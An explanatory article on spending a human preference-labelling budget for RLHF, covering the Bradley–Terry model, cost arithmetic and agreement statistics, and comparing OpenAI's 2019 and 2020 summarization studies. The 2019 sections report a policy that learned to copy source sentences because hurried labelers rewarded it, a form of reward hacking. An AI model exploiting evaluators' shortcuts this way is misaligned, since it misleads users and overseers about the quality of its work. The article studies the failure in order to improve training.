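# Many quick labels or fewer careful ones: how to spend a human preference labelling budget

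## What can a labelling budget buy?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of which output is better. Chatbot developers use it for qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as clarity or tact. The judgments mostly come from paid workers, called labellers or annotators, and a developer can afford only so many of their hours. The developer can spend those hours on many quick labels, which are judgments people make with little time, training or checking, or on fewer careful labels, for which people take longer, train first, write out their reasons or discuss the case.

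AI systems now supply many such judgments at a far lower price, but there is still demand for human ones. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that academic work finds AI-generated preference data about as good, yet the leading labs still treat human data as a competitive advantage.

### From a choice to a trained model

The process starts with a language model, a program that has learned to produce text by predicting the next word. Developers usually train it first on good answers that people wrote. They then collect comparisons, also called pairs, in which a person picks the better of two outputs for the same prompt.

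In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) take an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office in 2018. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The person preferred GPT-4's answer.

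The training data includes the prompt, the chosen output and the rejected output, but usually not the reason for the choice. This person may have cared about the correct name, the advice to check, or just the fuller reply. Some projects ask labellers how much better the chosen output is, on a scale of five or eight points, but as Lambert explains, developers commonly reduce the answer to a win or loss before training. "Chosen" means only that the labeller preferred that output to the other one on the screen, and both may be wrong.

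Developers ask for comparisons because judging is easier than writing. A person who cannot write a good poem or a correct proof can often tell which of two attempts is better.

Developers then use the comparisons to train a reward model, which scores outputs to predict which ones people will prefer. The reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number. Developers use its scores to train the policy, the language model that people will eventually use. The policy writes outputs, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) subtracted a penalty from the score when the policy drifted too far from the model it started as. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates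 people's judgment, and a policy trained hard enough on its scores finds outputs that score well but that nobody would like. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new policy's outputs and repeat the process.

Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same labels, so mistakes in them still affect the policy.

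### The Bradley–Terry model

A reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one dates from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same prompt, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. As Lambert points out, only differences matter, so adding ten to every score doesn't change any prediction.

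Training then looks for the scores that make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will pick A with probability 0.73. If the labeler picks A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31 (with natural logarithms). If the labeler picks B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31. Training moves the two scores apart if the labeler picked A and closer together if the labeler picked B. The size of the push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, which is 0.27 for A and 0.73 for B. A surprising label therefore has more effect on the scores, whether the reward model was wrong or the labeler misread the question.

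The method doesn't require all labelers to agree, so some disagreement does no harm. If the scores predict that 73 labelers in 100 will pick A and 27 will pick B, and they do, the labels' opposing effects cancel and the scores don't change. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the formula as a description of a noisy or unreliable labeler.

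### Five things to spend money on

The most obvious thing to buy is more pairs, because new prompts and outputs cover situations missing from the reward model's training data. Some pairs are more useful than others, though. In Liu, Shi and Sun's calculation, the information in a comparison depends partly on how far the two outputs differ in the features that the reward model uses, and partly on P × (1 − P), where P is the probability that one output wins. That product is 0.25 for an even contest and about 0.05 when one output wins 95% of the time, so labelling a pair with a predictable winner adds little information. Unfortunately, closely matched outputs are often hard to judge.

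A developer can instead use repeated labelling, which means buying several labels for each pair and combining them, often by majority vote. In *Clean or Annotate* (2021), a study of limited annotation budgets, 12,000 annotations can cover 12,000 examples once or 4,000 examples three times. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per comparison so that they could label as many comparisons as possible.

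A budget can also buy more time per label. A labeller with more time can read the whole source, look up a claim, run a piece of code or write down reasons before choosing. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large preference dataset in which annotators had to use a search engine whenever a comparison depended on facts. Each label took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes.

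A developer can also spend the budget on the labellers themselves. It can test applicants, pay them while they learn the task, give them feedback and stop employing those who do badly. For medical or mathematical questions, it may have to hire people with the relevant expertise and pay them the going rate for it.

The fifth thing a budget can buy is clearer instructions, because someone has to decide what "better" means before labellers can apply it. The OpenAI summarization team listed six qualities of a good summary, from how well it represents the post down to whether it matches the post's style. They told labellers to give more weight to the qualities near the top, but said they had no hard rules for trading one against another. General instructions are written once and can improve every later label, so they cost little per label in a big project. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also attached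 a guideline, first drafted by a language model, to each individual pair, and that cost grows with the number of pairs.

### The budget as a sum

These purchases differ in when the developer pays for them. Recruiting, training and writing instructions come mostly at the start. Minutes come with every label. A simple budget is therefore

B = F + n × c,

where B is the total, F the fixed cost, n the number of labels and c the cost of one label. The number of labels is itself the number of pairs times the labels per pair.

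In an invented example, the budget is 1,000 labeler hours. The quick plan takes 50 hours to set up and one minute per label, so the remaining 950 hours produce 57,000 labels. The careful plan takes 250 hours to set up, because 20 labelers train for 10 hours each and writing and testing the instructions takes another 50 hours. Each label then takes five minutes, so the remaining 750 hours produce 9,000 labels.

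| Total budget | Quick labels | Careful labels | Quick labels per careful label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 300 hours | 15,000 | 600 | 25 |
| 1,000 hours | 57,000 | 9,000 | 6.3 |
| 10,000 hours | 597,000 | 117,000 | 5.1 |

A careful label takes five times as long as a quick one in every row of the table, but in a small project it costs far more than five times as much, because the cost of training labellers is spread over so few labels. The table covers only cost, and experiments are needed to find out how many quick labels improve the reward model as much as one careful label.

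Liu, Zeng and colleagues put their cost per human-labelled pair at between $0.10 and $0.70. In their worked example, $50,000 buys 100,000 human-labelled pairs at $0.50 each. Splitting the same money evenly would buy 50,000 human-labelled pairs and 500,000 AI-labelled pairs at $0.05 each. The example doesn't include any fixed costs.

Lambert's account of commercial contracts suggests that this is optimistic. He describes a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one, and says buyers expect to throw out a larger share of the early batches, while they and the vendor are still working out what they want. Even if the vendor charges per label, those discarded labels are part of the buyer's startup cost.

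The cost per label also varies. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), a study of which pairs to label on a limited budget, assumes that cost is proportional to the number of pairs. It lists this as a limitation, since some pairs are harder to label than others. A developer who deliberately selects pairs of responses that are close in quality should also expect to pay for more labelling time per pair.

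### Accuracy, agreement and two kinds of error

Judging whether careful labels are better requires a reference judgment to check them against, such as a researcher's choice or one that several people reached by discussion. Label accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference judgment. Stiennon and colleagues measured accuracy against their own choices, leaving out pairs on which either the labeller or the researcher was indifferent. Random picking scores 50% with two outputs and 25% with four, so 60% accuracy is much less impressive with two. The error rate, written η, is the probability that a label is the opposite of the reference judgment.

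The agreement rate is how often two people choose the same output. It needs no reference judgment, so it is cheap to measure. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) observes that annotation teams consistently use it as their main measure of quality, even though the usual worry is how far labels are from the truth. A project can measure both. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a study of AI judges that favour their own outputs, three trained annotators rated each output. On a sample of 210 items, their ratings matched those of a more experienced team 91% of the time on average. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time.

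The link between the two numbers depends on the kind of mistake labelers make. Random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong option, are independent between labelers and unrelated to the content, so they average out with enough labels. Shared errors are mistakes that many labelers make in the same direction, for instance when a confident tone makes a wrong answer look right. Adding labels doesn't remove them, because the next labeler is likely to make the same mistake.

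How often two labelers agree does not show how accurate they are. If each is right on 80% of pairs of outputs and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they get the same 20% of pairs wrong, they agree on every pair, though each is still 80% accurate. Two labelers who were each right on only 20% of pairs, with independent errors, would also agree on 68%.

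Statisticians often model random error by giving each labeler a reliability β, so that the probability of preferring A becomes σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))). With a score difference of 1, a labeler with β = 2 picks the better output 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 only 62%. This makes errors more common on close pairs, which is more realistic than a single error rate for all pairs. But all labelers in this formula have the same underlying scores and differ only in how reliably they follow them, so it can't account for shared mistakes or for people who want different things.

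People often want different things. The opening example in Lambert's *Lecture 8* is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models. One rhymes neatly and the other is looser. Two careful readers can choose differently without either making an error. Liu, Zeng and colleagues kept finding such pairs even with trained annotators and a detailed protocol, and concluded that some preferences are "inherently ill-defined or non-universal".

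For these pairs, accuracy depends on who supplies the reference judgment. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compares one AI judge with two panels of human annotators who rated the same items. Both panels were internally consistent, with reliabilities of 0.79 and 0.83. The judge looked strongly validated against one panel, but its scores were uncorrelated with those of the other. The reliability figures gave no sign of this difference, and they could not establish which panel, if either, was right.

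One inexpensive check is to show a labeller the same pair again some weeks later. *Data Annotation as Measurement* notes that teams rarely do this. A labeller who makes a different choice the second time was probably close to guessing. If two labellers each repeat their choice but disagree with each other, they may have different views of what a good response is, or one of them may be repeating a mistake. Giving them more time per pair will not settle a difference of view, and a majority vote only shows which view is more common among the people hired. The developer has to decide whose standard the reward model should learn and write it into the instructions.

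## What went wrong with fast labels in the 2019 summarization experiments?

A year before Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, an overlapping OpenAI team bought tens of thousands of labels with very quick turnaround, and the resulting model learned an unintended habit. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either in a happy tone or with vivid physical description. In the two summarization tasks, it summarized news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail (CNN/DM) and Reddit posts from TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), a collection in which the posters had included their own short summaries. These human-written summaries are the reference summaries.

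Labelers saw four outputs at a time and picked the best. A labeler has to read the whole post before judging anything, so showing four outputs gets more out of that reading. The reward model's formula extends Bradley–Terry to four options:

P(labeler picks output i) = e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4)).

If four outputs have scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the model predicts that labelers will pick the first one 53% of the time and the last one 7% of the time. The team had first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but good labelers often used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's outputs changed.

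### Labels within half an hour

The team bought its labels from Scale AI, a data labelling company. It wanted them fast because it collected summarization labels while the policy was training, which is called online data collection. A reward model trained only on GPT-2's original summaries may misjudge the different summaries that the policy writes later. So the team kept sending the policy's latest summaries to labelers, and retrained the reward model 19 times during training on all the labels collected so far. If labels arrived late, training paused. OpenAI's 2019 post *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* puts the typical wait at about 30 minutes. Scale AI's own account of the project, published on its website as a customer story about OpenAI, gives a rate of roughly 5,000 labels an hour. At that rate, the 60,000 labels for the largest summarization runs would take 12 hours.

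Those figures describe the whole workforce, not the time one labeler spent on one choice, so a labeler could spend five minutes on a choice and still meet a half-hour deadline. The deadline mainly made it harder to check the labels. Scale AI described its problem as keeping quality up without having labelers check each other's work.

Scale tested its freelance labelers with hidden benchmark items. Ziegler and colleagues supplied short instructions and about 100 example comparisons. Scale taught the task to a few trusted labelers, had them label many of GPT-2's outputs, and kept the items on which several agreed. It then mixed these benchmark items into the freelancers' ordinary work, kept a running estimate of each freelancer's reliability, and removed those who did badly. It also occasionally compared labels with a small set from the researchers.

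This system could catch someone clicking at random, though sometimes too late, because the reward model might already have trained on that person's labels. The benchmark items came from the original GPT-2, so they looked less and less like the real work as the policy changed. I think the more serious weakness was that freelancers passed by agreeing with the trusted labelers. If the trusted labelers had picked up a bad habit, freelancers with the same habit would pass too.

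Quality control also required extra labelling. The 60,000 labels don't include answers to quality control questions or the work that Scale threw away. Ziegler and colleagues write that this overhead can easily exceed the number of labels needed for a short training run, although it was modest for their longer runs.

### A model that copied

Labelers preferred summaries from the model trained on 60,000 labels to the reference summaries for 96% of TL;DR posts and 84% of CNN/DM articles. Each percentage is based on 1,024 posts or articles, with three labelers voting on each.

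Ziegler and colleagues found these numbers worrying and looked at what the model was writing. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/DM. By OpenAI's count, only about 1% of sentences in the TL;DR reference summaries and about 3% in the CNN/DM ones appeared in the source.

The model was somewhat selective about what it copied. Its summary began with the post's first three words 28% of the time on TL;DR, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "so". The untrained GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the labels may not have taught the model to do it. Labelers preferred lead-3, a program that always copied the first three sentences, to the trained model for 55% of TL;DR posts and 60% of CNN/DM articles. They also preferred lead-3 to the reference summaries for 97% of TL;DR posts and 89%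 of CNN/DM articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers that a summary was bad if it included information missing from the text, and didn't mention copying. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model on each dataset and counted those that made only statements the source supported:

| Model | Accurate on TL;DR | Accurate on CNN/DM |
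| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 without further training | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on reference summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on reference summaries, then on labels | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Trained on labels only (the copier) | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

The models that paraphrased more did it badly, often swapping names or merging sentences into false statements. A careful labeler might well have preferred the model that copied to any of them.

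But accuracy doesn't explain why labelers rejected human-written summaries, which OpenAI's researchers found accurate and better at capturing the overall message. Their other explanation is that copying is quick to check. A labeler can verify a copied sentence by finding it in the source, without having to understand the source and compare meanings as they would for a paraphrase. The company's post describes labelers who "want to work as quickly as possible" and can do so by choosing summaries that copy. The paper suggests only that the model may be exploiting such shortcuts.

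Later work supports this explanation for Reddit posts more than for news. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers much more thoroughly, and those labellers still preferred lead-3 to the CNN/DM reference summaries. The researchers then read the 20 of 143 comparisons in which labellers had favoured lead-3 most strongly. In 13 of them the reference summary left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The references came from "highlights" on the news sites, often written for someone who had already seen the headline. On TL;DR, however, simple copying did poorly with the trained labellers, so the 97% vote for lead-3 in 2019 looks like a fault in the labelling.

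Length may explain some of that vote. The 2019 model's summaries were 55 to 75 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, while Reddit users' summaries had no minimum length. Stiennon and colleagues found that reference summaries under 16 tokens were usually poor, and kept only posts with references of 24 to 48 tokens.

### Who agreed with whom

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement after the fact on two of the tasks. Five different labelers had answered each query in a 5% subset. Two of the authors labelled a sample of 100 of these queries, all with outputs from the original GPT-2.

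| Agreement on the best of four | Sentiment | TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random picking | 25% | 25% |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |
| An author and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two authors | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text puts the authors' agreement with labelers at 38% on sentiment and 46% on TL;DR. The appendix gives those same figures for agreement between two labelers, so the main text probably uses the wrong row of the table, and the appendix is the better guide.

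On TL;DR, labelers agreed with each other 8 percentage points more often than with the authors. That gap alone is weak evidence, since the combined error is about 5 points. It is more useful to compare the observed agreement with what we'd expect if labelers had simply been noisier than the authors.

If labelers had the authors' standard but guessed at random on some of the items, replacing one author with a labeler would multiply the agreement above chance by some factor k, and replacing both would multiply it by k². On TL;DR, two authors were 36 points above chance and two labelers were 21 points above it, so k² is 21/36 and k is 0.76. An author and a labeler should therefore agree about 52% of the time (25 + 0.76 × 36), but they agreed only 38% of the time. The gap is roughly two and a half standard errors, allowing for the uncertainty in all three rates. For sentiment, the same calculation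 gives 47%, which is well within the error of the observed 44%.

The sentiment labels look like the authors' judgments with a lot of random error added, while the TL;DR labels look as if labelers shared a standard that the authors didn't have. That standard was most likely a preference for copied text, though agreement rates can't show what it was. Scale's filtering may also have contributed, because it kept freelancers who chose as the trusted labelers did. The sample is small and doesn't cover the later summaries, when the policy was copying most of the time. Still, the pattern is consistent with the outcome, since training worked on sentiment and went wrong on TL;DR.

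### More labels did not fix it

A small number of labels was enough for the style tasks. Labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 labels to the original GPT-2 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% for descriptiveness. Quadrupling the data to 20,000 labels made almost no difference. The 5,000-label model won 48% of sentiment comparisons and 47% of descriptiveness comparisons against the 20,000-label model. Labeling the policy's latest outputs instead of the original model's also made no clear difference.

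For summarization the results jump around:

| Comparison | Wins for 60,000 labels, TL;DR | Wins for 60,000 labels, CNN/DM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Against 15,000 labels | 79% | 47% |
| Against 30,000 labels | 40% | 62% |

With 1,024 posts or articles per comparison, the choice of posts adds an error of only about 1.5 points, so it can't explain a result as low as 40%. Differences between training runs probably can, because two runs with the same settings can produce quite different models. Ziegler and colleagues note that repeating runs with human labelers is expensive. The 40% result therefore doesn't show that the extra 30,000 labels did harm.

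The authors saw a clearer benefit from more labels in ROUGE, an automatic score for how much wording a summary shares with the reference. On TL;DR, the average score rises from 10.1 with 15,000 labels to 11.0 with 30,000 and 11.2 with 60,000. On CNN/DM, however, it falls from 29.6 to 27.0 and then recovers only to 28.7, which is hard to see as a benefit of more labels.

Even a steady rise in the win rate would have been hard to interpret, because the judges came from the same Scale workforce and followed the same instructions as the labelers who supplied the training data. A model that learned the labelers' shortcut better would win more of the judges' votes.

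### Batches and easier questions

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that "the limiting factor in our experiments is data quality", and that online collection had made the quality worse. One of their side experiments suggests that the training method could work with correct labels. They replaced the human with a program that always picked the continuation a sentiment classifier scored highest. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these error-free choices, the policy did nearly as well on the classifier's score as one trained on that score directly.

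The experiments can't show how much of the damage came from haste, because they had no slow-label group for comparison. The team also collected a set of labels on only the original GPT-2's outputs. These didn't need a quick turnaround, but they got one because the team had expected online collection to be crucial. Vague instructions could have produced much of the same result. A line telling labelers to mark down copying would have been easy to add, although labelers in a hurry might then have found another shortcut.

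The team's first proposal was to collect labels in large batches and keep the reward model fixed while the policy trained between batches. Each new batch would still cover the policy's latest behavior, but the team would have time to find bad labels before training on them. Stiennon and colleagues switched to batches in 2020 and supervised labelers much more closely. Anthropic later proposed retraining on fresh human feedback about once a week, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

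The other proposal was to ask less ambiguous questions. All four summaries on a labeler's screen may be flawed. One may invent a detail and another omit the ending, and honest people will weigh those flaws differently. Even Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on the best summary only 61% of the time. They doubted that averaging more labels would solve all the practical problems, partly because careless labelers are hard to spot when careful ones disagree so much. They suggested asking labelers to describe what is wrong with a summary or to propose a correction. Two labelers who name different problems may each accept that the other's is real, which makes their work easier to check. But writing a description takes longer than clicking on a summary, so the same budget would buy fewer answers.

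## How did the 2020 summarization project train its labelers, and what did that achieve?

For its next summarization project, OpenAI again asked labelers to pick the better summary, but this time the researchers trained and supervised the labelers themselves. *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's web article on the project, explains that the 2019 labelers had often given high ratings to summaries the researchers thought were average, and that the quality of the trained models reflected this. The team hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge, and built its own labelling website.

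Stiennon and colleagues also set a clearer goal, which was to produce summaries of under 48 tokens that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They hired labelers because they couldn't do enough comparisons themselves, so a good labeler was one who made the same choices a researcher would.

### How the team trained and supervised its labelers

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They hired a few labelers to make comparisons too, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for the larger group. The instructions for Reddit posts came with a glossary of Reddit slang, a worked comparison and answers to questions the first labelers had asked.

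New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they saw straight away which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Without the reason, a labeler who got a pair wrong would have to guess what they had overlooked. The team kept those who met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers. It paid them by the hour, so nobody earned more by rushing.

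In the main labelling work, labelers first read each summary without seeing the post and wrote down what they took it to mean, in notes that Stiennon and colleagues call naive interpretations. Someone who has just read a post about a quarrel knows who "he" is, and may not notice that the summary never makes it clear. Reading the summary first exposes this problem. It probably also made the shortcut suspected in 2019, searching for copied sentences, less tempting, because labelers had already done much of the work it would avoid when they worked out what the summary meant. The notes may not all be first impressions, since labelers may have edited them after reading the post, according to OpenAI's description of the dataset, copied on the software directory Ecosyste.ms.

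Labelers then read the post and marked their choice on a 9-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was. The team trained the reward model only on which summary won and used the confidence scores to check labels.

Most pairs went to a single labeler, but 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool that others answered too. The team used agreement on this pool as a rough measure of each person's work, and showed labelers the cases on which they had disagreed. The researchers occasionally labelled pairs themselves to measure how often each labeler agreed with them. Labelers could ask questions and argue about difficult pairs in a shared chat room, come to office hours, and sometimes discuss their disagreements with a researcher on a video call. The team fired the weakest performers and kept good labelers for the whole project.

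The project also watched for drift, a gradual change in the standard that labelers apply. Most batches included pairs comparing a reference summary with one from the supervised baseline, a model trained only to imitate reference summaries. A change in how often labelers preferred the reference summary would probably have meant that their standard had changed, but the share stayed roughly constant. This check can't detect a mistake that labelers had been making since the first batch.

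The procedure grew stricter as the project went on, so the 64,832 published comparisons didn't all get the same care.

### How often labelers matched the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues measured agreement on several sets of summary pairs. The main comparison uses pairs from a supervised baseline with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), because the researchers had labelled more of these than of any other kind.

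| Who agreed with whom | Pairs | Agreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labeler and researcher | Both summaries from the 1.3-billion baseline | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers | Both summaries from the 1.3-billion baseline | 73% ± 4 |
| Labeler and researcher | Whole training set (estimate) | 73% ± 3 |
| Two labelers | Training set | 72% |
| Labeler and researcher | Main evaluation of the finished models | 73% ± 3 |
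| Two researchers | Pairs they had discussed | About 95% |

The first two rows show that labelers agreed with a researcher about as often as another researcher would have. The 4-point gap between the rows has a standard error of about 4.5, so it doesn't show that labelers understood the task better than the researchers did.

Agreement rates vary a lot with the pair of summaries being compared. The least proficient labelers agreed with the researchers about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from the same trained policy. The most proficient agreed with them about 85% of the time on the easiest pairs, which were a baseline summary and a reference summary. Researchers' agreement with each other also ranged from about 65% to 80% across these kinds of pairs, so differences in pair difficulty could explain most of the spread among labelers.

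One pair of summaries that the team picked out as difficult shows why. A woman whose mother left when she was 14 is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law and is having trouble organizing her bridesmaids. The first summary covers both problems but wrongly says she doubts whether to try on dresses at all. The second is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and causing offence. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. Better training wouldn't necessarily produce a unanimous vote, because the instructions had no fixed rule for weighing accuracy against coverage.

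Some of the 23% of labels that differed from a researcher's may have been correct, because the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Suppose that each pair has a correct answer and that everyone's errors are independent. Two researchers who agree 73% of the time would each be right about 84% of the time (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73). A labeler who matches one of them 77% of the time would then be right about 90% of the time (0.90 × 0.84 + 0.10 × 0.16 ≈ 0.77). The margins of error are too wide to take the 90% at face value, but the labels could easily have been more than 77% accurate. If researchers and labelers made the same mistakes, the labels would be less accurate than this calculation implies.

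Researchers who talked a pair over ended up with the same choice 95% of the time, so most of their disagreements were not fixed differences of taste. One researcher may have pointed out a detail the other had missed, or may simply have been more persuasive. The agreement rate doesn't distinguish between these explanations. The team didn't discuss every training pair this way. Doing so would have taken at least two people's time for each label.

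Kaufmann and colleagues report a similar agreement rate from OpenAI's 2022 work on training models to follow instructions. Labelers agreed with each other 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time, after a screening that favoured people who agreed with the researchers. OpenAI acknowledges that using researchers as the reference has limits. It considers summary quality fairly straightforward to judge, but says that on tasks where people disagree about what a model should do, developers should involve members of the affected groups, both to define good behaviour and to label.

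### Why 77% can't be set beside 38%

In 2019 an author and a labeler agreed on 38% of TL;DR questions. Agreement was about twice as high in 2020, but the increase can't all be attributed to labeler training, because the 2019 labelers chose among four summaries and the 2020 labelers chose between two, which doubles the rate of chance agreement.

Subtracting chance doesn't fix the problem either, since picking the best of four is a different task from comparing two. For the four outputs from the previous section, with scores of 2, 1, 1 and 0, two people who choose independently according to the reward model's formula would agree on the best one 37% of the time. With the same care and competence, they would agree on an average of 62% of pairs if they compared the outputs two at a time. The summaries also came from different models in the two years, and the 2020 rates leave out pairs on which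 someone was indifferent.

Comparisons within each year are safer. In 2019, researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time and with labelers only 38%. In 2020, they agreed with each other 73% of the time and with labelers 77%, so the gap had closed.

Labelers' agreement with each other also fits this. On TL;DR in 2019, labelers agreed with each other more often than with the researchers. In 2020 this was reversed. On pairs from the 1.3-billion baseline, two labelers agreed 69% of the time, while a labeler and a researcher agreed 78% of the time (the 77% above, from a slightly different calculation). The size of this gap is weak evidence, because the researchers may have labelled easier pairs, or pairs that went to better labelers.

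In the appendix to the 2020 paper, Stiennon and colleagues also tested a crude rule that always picks the summary with more wording copied from the post. The rule matched the researchers' choices 62% ± 4 of the time and the labelers' choices 58% ± 1 of the time. If labelers had still been using copying as a shortcut, the rule should have matched their choices more often than the researchers', but it matched them slightly less often.

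The team found that its labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, which led the trained models to write summaries close to the maximum length. It is less clear whether this preference was an error. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) suggests that labelers may have rewarded complete information without considering how well a summary compressed it. On the baseline pairs, though, always picking the longer summary matched the researchers' choices 56% of the time and the labelers' 54%, so if the preference was an error, the researchers may have shared it.

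### Careful labelers, one label each

Stiennon and colleagues write that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours" and a lot of researcher time. Two thousand hours would be just under two minutes for each published comparison, and 5,000 hours would be a little over four and a half. Either way, the judgments would be fairly short, and much of the care went into preparing and supervising the labelers. These figures don't include the researchers' own time.

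The team spent heavily on its labelers but still usually bought only one label per pair, although it knew that a vote among three labelers would match the researchers more often.

This makes more sense if training and extra labels fix different problems. Training a labeler can correct a shared error, such as a preference for copied sentences, in every label that person later produces. Second and third labels on the same pair mostly reduce random error, which the reward model can partly average out across pairs anyway. The team gave only throughput as its reason, but its choices are consistent with this explanation.

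The single labels were good enough to train a reward model that did about as well as one labeler. On pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter baseline, the larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) agreed with the researchers 78% ± 4% of the time.

The team also tried throwing out the weaker labels. For each labeler, it estimated the confidence level above which their choices would match the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below that level were less useful for training than those above it, but including them still made the reward model more accurate. Leaving out labelers with lower agreement rates didn't help either.

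Quantity seems to have mattered more than quality here, but all these labels came from people who had passed the training and were working under supervision, so the result may not support quick labels in general. Even 65%, the bottom of the range, is better than chance, so labels of that quality still push the scores the right way more often than not. Workers with no training, or with a shared bad habit, might have done more harm.

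Filtering is also a poor test of how to spend a budget, because the team dropped labels it had already paid for without replacing them. A developer planning a project can spend the same money on something else, such as more time per pair. The filtering experiments didn't compare the weak labels with the careful labels the same money could buy, which would have been the useful comparison. The paper gives no figures for how much accuracy the reward model lost.

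The team required confident labels only in the validation set, the held-out comparisons it used to choose between candidate reward models. Labels there had to be above the 80% confidence level. A mislabelled pair in a training set of 64,832 has little effect, but noise in a validation set makes it harder to tell which of two similar reward models is better.

### What the project proves

The models were much better than those of 2019. Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own summaries about 70% of the time, or 65% after an adjustment for length. OpenAI had changed almost everything else along with the labeling, so the improvement can't be credited to the labels alone.

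| | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest model | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion parameters |
| Starting point of the policy | GPT-2 with no summarization training (main runs) | A model already trained on reference summaries |
| When labels were collected | While the policy trained | In large batches between training runs |
| Summaries per question | Four | Two |
| Length of summaries | 55 to 75 tokens | Under 48 tokens |
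| Posts | The general TL;DR collection | A filtered set, about two thirds of it on relationships |
| Labelers | Freelancers managed by Scale | Contractors trained by the researchers |

The 2020 policies' starting point makes it particularly hard to credit labeler training with ending the copying. Ziegler and colleagues had also trained a version of their 2019 policy that began from a model trained on reference summaries. With the same fast labelling system, that version copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR, compared with 71% for the version that began from plain GPT-2. The 2020 policies all began from a supervised model, so they might have copied little even with the old labels.

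Model size probably mattered too. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), an open reproduction of the TL;DR work, found that summary quality rose with model size. Its models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters did better than OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, judged the summaries, so labeler training can't account for the difference.

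The labels themselves are stronger evidence. On TL;DR, the 2019 labelers chose the copying model 80% of the time over the supervised policy, which copied less. The trained labelers of 2020 gave simple copying poor ratings on Reddit posts. A bigger model or a better starting point can't explain this change in how labelers judged copied sentences. The gap between labelers and researchers also closed, so the labelling changes probably fixed the shared error of 2019. Nobody can say which change did it, because the team didn't test the feedback, the interpretations, the hourly pay and the other changes separately.

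In the reviews NeurIPS published of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), reviewers noticed the missing comparisons. One asked whether the team had tested its claim that collecting labels in batches was better than collecting them during training. Another wanted the experiments to include the 2019 method, and objected that a close relationship with labelers "cannot be a good contribution". That reviewer later raised the paper's score by four points, but a comparison with the 2019 method would still have been useful.

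A commenter in a forum discussion, also titled *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, was similarly unimpressed by the finding that working closely with annotators helps. The commenter wrote that people who label data for a living already knew this, and that researchers who use cheap crowdsourcing do so because they lack time and money. The commenter's more serious worry, which had also applied in 2019, was that the people who judged the finished models seemed to be the ones who had supplied the training labels. In 2020, though, the researchers checked some of the evaluation pairs and agreed with the labelers 73% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other. If the models had been winning mainly by appealing to labelers' quirks that the researchers didn't share, that rate should have been lower.

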